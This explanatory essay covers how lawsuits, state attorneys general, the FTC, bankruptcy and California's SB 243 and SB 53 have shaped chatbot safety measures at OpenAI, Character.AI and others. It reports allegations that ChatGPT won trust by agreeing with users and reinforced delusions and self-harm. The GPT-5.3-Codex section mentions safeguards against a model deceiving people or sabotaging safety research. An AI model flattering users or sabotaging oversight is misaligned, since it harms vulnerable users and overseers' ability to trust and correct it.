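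Free safety tools help much less when cost isn't the obstacle. Meta could easily have built the parental controls its staff asked for, but its managers refused. xAI could have used ShieldGemma 2, a free tool that screens images for sexually explicit and violent content. Google released it in March 2025, nine months before X gave all its users Grok's image editing tool. Many of Grok's bikini pictures might have passed a filter for explicit content, but X's own safety teams had also given warnings, and X released the editing tool anyway.

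## What have lawsuits and regulators changed?

Outside pressure has sometimes changed managers' decisions. ChatGPT had no parental controls for almost three years, although a nonprofit controlled OpenAI the whole time. OpenAI announced them one week after Adam Raine's parents sued and launched them within five weeks of the lawsuit.

### Lawsuits and the changes that followed

The companies that have changed their products most visibly after being sued are OpenAI and Character.AI, whose app lets people chat with invented characters. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has questioned both.

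| Legal or political event | What the company changed | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| August 26, 2025: the Raines sue OpenAI | September 2: OpenAI announces parental controls, which it launches on September 29 | The work had "already been underway" |
| September 16, 2025: parents testify to a Senate committee | Same day: OpenAI announces software that estimates users' ages | Teenagers' safety comes before privacy and freedom |
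| September and October 2025: more families sue Character.AI, the FTC questions seven companies, and California passes a chatbot law | October 29: Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chats for under-18s | News reports and questions from regulators |
| June 2026: Florida sues OpenAI | August: OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens | OpenAI works with experts to add safeguards |
| October 2026: eight states sue OpenAI, and the FTC confirms new subpoenas | No change clearly linked to these events by early December | OpenAI wants rules for the whole industry |

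OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) promised that parents would be able to link their account to their teenager's, switch off some features and get an alert if ChatGPT detected acute distress. The post doesn't mention the Raines. OpenAI said it had already started the work, which is believable because five weeks is a short time to design, build and test such controls. The lawsuit better explains the timing of the announcement, since OpenAI announced the controls before they were ready and gave itself a month to finish them. Belanger's *Critics slam OpenAI's parental controls* (2025) describes a series of safety announcements that began on the day the Raines sued.

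The evidence about Character.AI is stronger because the company itself cited outside pressure. It said it had "received questions from regulators" about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly", according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Its ban on chatbot conversations for under-18s affected about 10% of its 20 million users. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reports that the ban would take full effect by November 25. Until then, the company limited under-18s to two hours of chat a day.

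Character.AI didn't credit the families suing it, but a company in court has reason not to. The effect of the lawsuits is also hard to separate from that of reporters and regulators, who learned much of what they knew from the lawsuits. The day before the announcement, two senators had proposed banning AI companions for minors.

Most of these changes are safeguards that parents can see, but parents still can't find out how often ChatGPT fails to notice distress. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky welcome the new mode, which starts automatically when ChatGPT knows or suspects that a user is a teenager. The mode adds content safeguards and limits how human the chatbot can pretend to be, but Torney and Radesky still want evidence that these protections work.

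Controls that depend on parents also have limits. In testimony published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), a mother said Character.AI's chatbots had manipulated and sexually exploited her son for months, even though she had set screen time limits and parental controls and kept him off social media.

### States and the FTC

Families sued over chatbot harm before states did. Kentucky filed the first such lawsuit by a state in January 2026, against Character.AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026).

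In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. In 2023, the company had promised 20% of its computing power over four years to research on controlling AI smarter than people. Florida alleges that OpenAI provided only 1% to 2%, on its oldest and weakest chips, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. Outsiders had no way to check how much it provided. If a court agrees with Florida, OpenAI could have to pay because its voluntary promise deceived consumers.

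On October 14, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that it designed ChatGPT to win users' trust by agreeing with them, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to hurt themselves or others. They want penalties, damages and court-ordered changes to ChatGPT. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some demands would also restrict self-improving AI unless OpenAI can show that the AI is aligned with human values. These demands go well beyond protecting teenagers, and a court may doubt that consumer law covers them.

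*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the same legal approach has won $942 million from Meta. OpenAI took in about that much every nine days in the third quarter of 2026. A similar penalty would hurt OpenAI, which is already losing money, but wouldn't threaten its survival.

The FTC's investigation covers both companies with mission guardians. In October, the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models (Axios, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). A subpoena can obtain internal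 records that researchers can't get by sending scripted messages, such as how often a crisis check fails to flag real users in crisis. The public will see those records only if the FTC brings a case or publishes its findings.

### How liability changes the launch decision

In the launch decision described earlier, the homework company bears only 20% of the harm, so it doesn't wait six weeks for its safeguard. It would wait if its share were above one third.

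Suppose that half of that 20% comes from lost customers and half from lawsuits. The lawsuit half depends on how many harmed families sue, how many of those get paid, and how much of their loss the payment covers. If 40% sue, half of them get paid, and payments cover half the loss, the company pays for

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10%

of the harm. Now suppose that earlier cases have made families and lawyers more confident, so that 60% sue, 70% of them get paid, and payments cover 60% of the loss. Lawsuits then cost the company about 25% of the harm, which raises its total share to 35%. Waiting now saves it 35% of $120 million, or $42 million, and still costs $40 million, so it waits. No court has ordered it to do anything, and its directors may care exactly as much about teenagers as before.

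Courts can also make companies pay for harm to families who never sue. If a company pays for only one harm in five, damages in each case would have to be five times the loss to cover all the harm. Punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct, can have that effect, and so can penalties that a state collects without waiting for each family to sue.

### Slow cases, private settlements and disputed causes

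Lawsuits move more slowly than product launches. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, after the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, and settled in January 2026. The Raines have waited more than fifteen months for a trial in their case against OpenAI. OpenAI launched, retired and replaced GPT-4o before any court decided whether it was a defective product. A manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's user numbers may expect to change jobs before a verdict.

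Settlements pay families sooner than trials would, but they leave everyone else with less information. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google settled five cases brought by families, on confidential terms and without admitting liability (Levine, 2026, *Character.AI & Google Move to Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*). Because the terms are confidential, other chatbot makers don't know how much a death linked to a chatbot costs a company. They may underestimate it, and the next family may accept too little. The settlements also ended the cases before a jury could decide whether the chatbot had caused the harm.

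Causation is likely to be the hardest question at trial. In Tech Justice Law's June 2026 complaint, *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, a 34-year-old Californian alleges that GPT-4o affirmed his belief that he was Jesus Christ and encouraged him on the day he attempted suicide in March 2025. Doctors had diagnosed him with bipolar disorder in 2024, and he had a manic episode on a plane in February 2025, before most of the conversations he relies on. OpenAI could argue that his illness caused the attempt. His lawyers could answer that some of a chatbot's hundreds of millions of users will certainly be manic, and that GPT-4o made him worse.

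Both arguments may be partly right, so a jury would have to judge how much the chatbot contributed to the harm. Chat logs would help, since they record every message. People who sue a drug or car maker rarely have such a complete record of what the product did.

### A company too poor to pay

Even a family that wins its case may collect little if the company has run out of money. Character.AI, which investors valued at $1 billion in 2023, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Two former Google employees, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, founded the company in 2021 and have since returned to Google. After the first lawsuits, the company added pop-ups that directed users to mental health resources, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN report.

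Character.AI partly blamed its bankruptcy filing on "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", but it would have lost money without them. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarizes figures that the news site 404 Media took from the chief executive's court declaration. Character.AI spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026, it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. OpenAI also loses money, but it has been able to raise more.

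Safety measures may have added to Character.ai's problems. The ban on open-ended chats affected about two million users. The company had sold its product mainly on free-ranging conversation, so it had little else to offer teenagers after the ban. 404 Media's *Lobotomized Character.ai Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* also describes users' anger at new filters, age checks and advertisements.

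In early December, a newly formed company called Smirks and Pangs won the auction for Character.AI's app with a bid of over $32 million. The cash portion is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney, which had demanded in 2025 that Character.AI remove its characters, will pay another $20 million for a license to some of the company's technology and for certain legal claims. Together, the two deals are worth about $52 million, roughly 5% of the company's 2023 valuation. Character.AI owes more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

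That leaves little for anyone with a new claim. Bankruptcy automatically halts most lawsuits against a company, including any that families had filed that summer. Lenders with collateral and the professionals who run the case normally collect first, and people with unproven injury claims share whatever is left with other ordinary creditors. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) explains that a buyer can take the assets "free and clear" of many old claims if certain conditions are met. The app could therefore keep running under a new owner who owes the earlier victims nothing.

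This also makes lawsuits less of a deterrent while a company is still operating. If managers expect the company to run out of money within a year, a $500 million verdict in three years is no worse for them than a $50 million one. The families who settled in January were in a better position because they had also sued Google, which could afford to pay.

Regulators could still influence the sale. In November, 42 attorneys general moved to block it over the privacy of users' chats. They said the data covered more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) then stated that the buyer would not receive accounts or data from users under 18. The timing suggests the objection prompted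 this exclusion, though the company didn't give it as the reason. The court will consider the sale on December 7 and 8.

### What California requires of companion chatbots

A law can require a safeguard before anyone gets hurt. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Their operators must

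- tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise
- have a procedure to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, including referrals to a crisis service, and publish its details
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human
- take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from showing those minors sexual images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

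Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If the homework company had no crisis procedure and 5,000 injured users each sued over one violation, it would owe at least $5 million, which is what its crisis check costs in a year.

The company might argue that a homework tutor isn't a companion. The law exempts some tools built only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, and courts would have to decide whether that exemption covers a tutor that remembers a girl and discusses her unhappiness with her.

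SB 243 also doesn't set an accuracy standard for crisis procedures, so it gives covered companies much more reason to have a procedure than to make it accurate. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service, but not how many times they missed a user in crisis. A chatbot that makes 10,000 referrals could be catching nearly all users in danger or only half of them.

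### SB 53 and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53, also in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any significant change within 30 days. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and may not mislead the public about how well they follow their framework. The law concerns catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, so it doesn't cover a chatbot's reply to a distressed teenager. Only California's attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

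The first public dispute came within weeks, after OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity danger under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that the framework required special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and alleged that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. Nolan (2026) sets out both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

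OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and that its tests suggested GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation.

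SB 53 turned this into a dispute over whether OpenAI had broken the law, even though the legislature had written none of the safeguards involved. A year earlier, the dispute would have been only about whether the company had kept its word. The law's main strength is that a company now risks a penalty as well as bad publicity if it drops a promised safeguard to launch on time.

The same rule gives companies a reason to promise less. If a developer's framework promises outside testing before every launch, skipping the tests once breaks the law. If it promises outside testing "where appropriate", the developer can skip the tests with much less risk. Its lawyers will prefer the weaker promise, even if its safety staff intend to test every time. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the legal minimum as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice".

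Three months after the dispute, OpenAI published a separate framework for complying with state and European law. It omits some of the older document's promises, which fits this prediction. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic also weakened its promise to pause. In both cases, only the timing suggests that the law was the cause, and Anthropic gave other reasons. SB 53 does make such retreats easier to notice, because a company has to publish the new version and justify the change. The state would have to set its own minimum safeguards to prevent the retreats themselves.

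The penalty is also small for OpenAI, which earned $1 million about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. One violation would cost it far less than a delayed launch, so the law probably deters companies more through embarrassment than through fines.

### What the industry objects to

OpenAI's most common objection is that states will create conflicting rules. In March 2025, when 741 AI bills were pending in state legislatures, it asked the White House to let federal rules override state ones (preemption). Under the proposal, companies that voluntarily let a federal agency review their models would have received protection from liability, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025).

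The burden is smaller than the number of bills suggests, since most bills never become law and many overlap. But different age checks in fifty states would be expensive, especially for a small company like the maker of the homework chatbot. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* also argues that no state can match the federal government's expertise in testing the most advanced systems. That argument is persuasive for biological weapons, where the relevant knowledge may be secret, but it doesn't apply to a crisis check, which a state health department could judge well.

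By June 2026, OpenAI (2026) supported SB 53 and similar laws in other states as steps towards a federal framework that would replace them. It also backed independent audits of how companies protect young users, which could show outsiders how well a crisis check works. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of one such federal plan, warns that there might be no working rules for years, because Congress could abolish state rules with one vote but a federal agency would need that long to build the tests to replace them.

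The industry also objects to open-ended liability. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* reports that OpenAI backed such a bill in April 2026, warning of a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements". A sound economic argument for some limits is that a company pays for the harm its product causes but can't charge for all the good it does. If the six-week delay cost users $110 million of benefit, an early launch would be slightly better for society, but a homework company that had to pay for all the harm would still wait. Belanger found ChatGPT users who were already angry about the new restrictions and wanted OpenAI to treat them like adults.

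The argument would be stronger if companies already paid for most of the harm. Limiting liability for catastrophes also reduces a company's share of the cost most when the harm is greatest, which is when the company may be unable to pay in full anyway.

OpenAI told the eight states that it wanted policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". That is reasonable because, as in the launch table, neither company wants to wait while the other launches. But a court ruling against OpenAI would also be a warning to its rivals, and an industry-wide law would not help people whom ChatGPT has already harmed.

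### Who can enforce what

| Route | Who can use it | What it can achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBC charter | Stockholders with a large enough stake | A ruling that directors failed to balance profit with other interests | Stockholders rarely gain from a costlier safeguard |
| OpenAI's restructuring agreements | The attorneys general of California and Delaware | Enforcement of the safety committee's powers and the rule that mission comes first in safety decisions | They bind one company and set no standard for consumer safeguards |
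| SB 53 | California's attorney general | Penalties for breaking a published framework | The company writes the framework |
| SB 243 | Anyone injured by a violation | Damages and an order to comply | It sets no standard of accuracy |
| State consumer protection law | State attorneys general | Penalties and court-ordered changes | Cases are slow, and the state must prove unfair or deceptive conduct |
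| Damages claim | Injured people and their families | Compensation and sometimes an order for safeguards | The family must prove causation, and the company must be able to pay |

If the homework company dropped its crisis check and the girl came to harm, her parents could themselves bring only a claim under SB 243 and a claim for damages. Any other legal action would depend on a state official or a stockholder choosing to bring it.

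The parents would have a stronger case if they combined a negligence claim with one under SB 243. In an ordinary negligence claim, they would have to persuade a jury that a careful company would have built a crisis check, and the company would bring experts to say otherwise. SB 243 largely settles that question for the chatbots it covers, because it requires a crisis procedure. The parents would still need the company's records to show that a working check would have made a difference that night.
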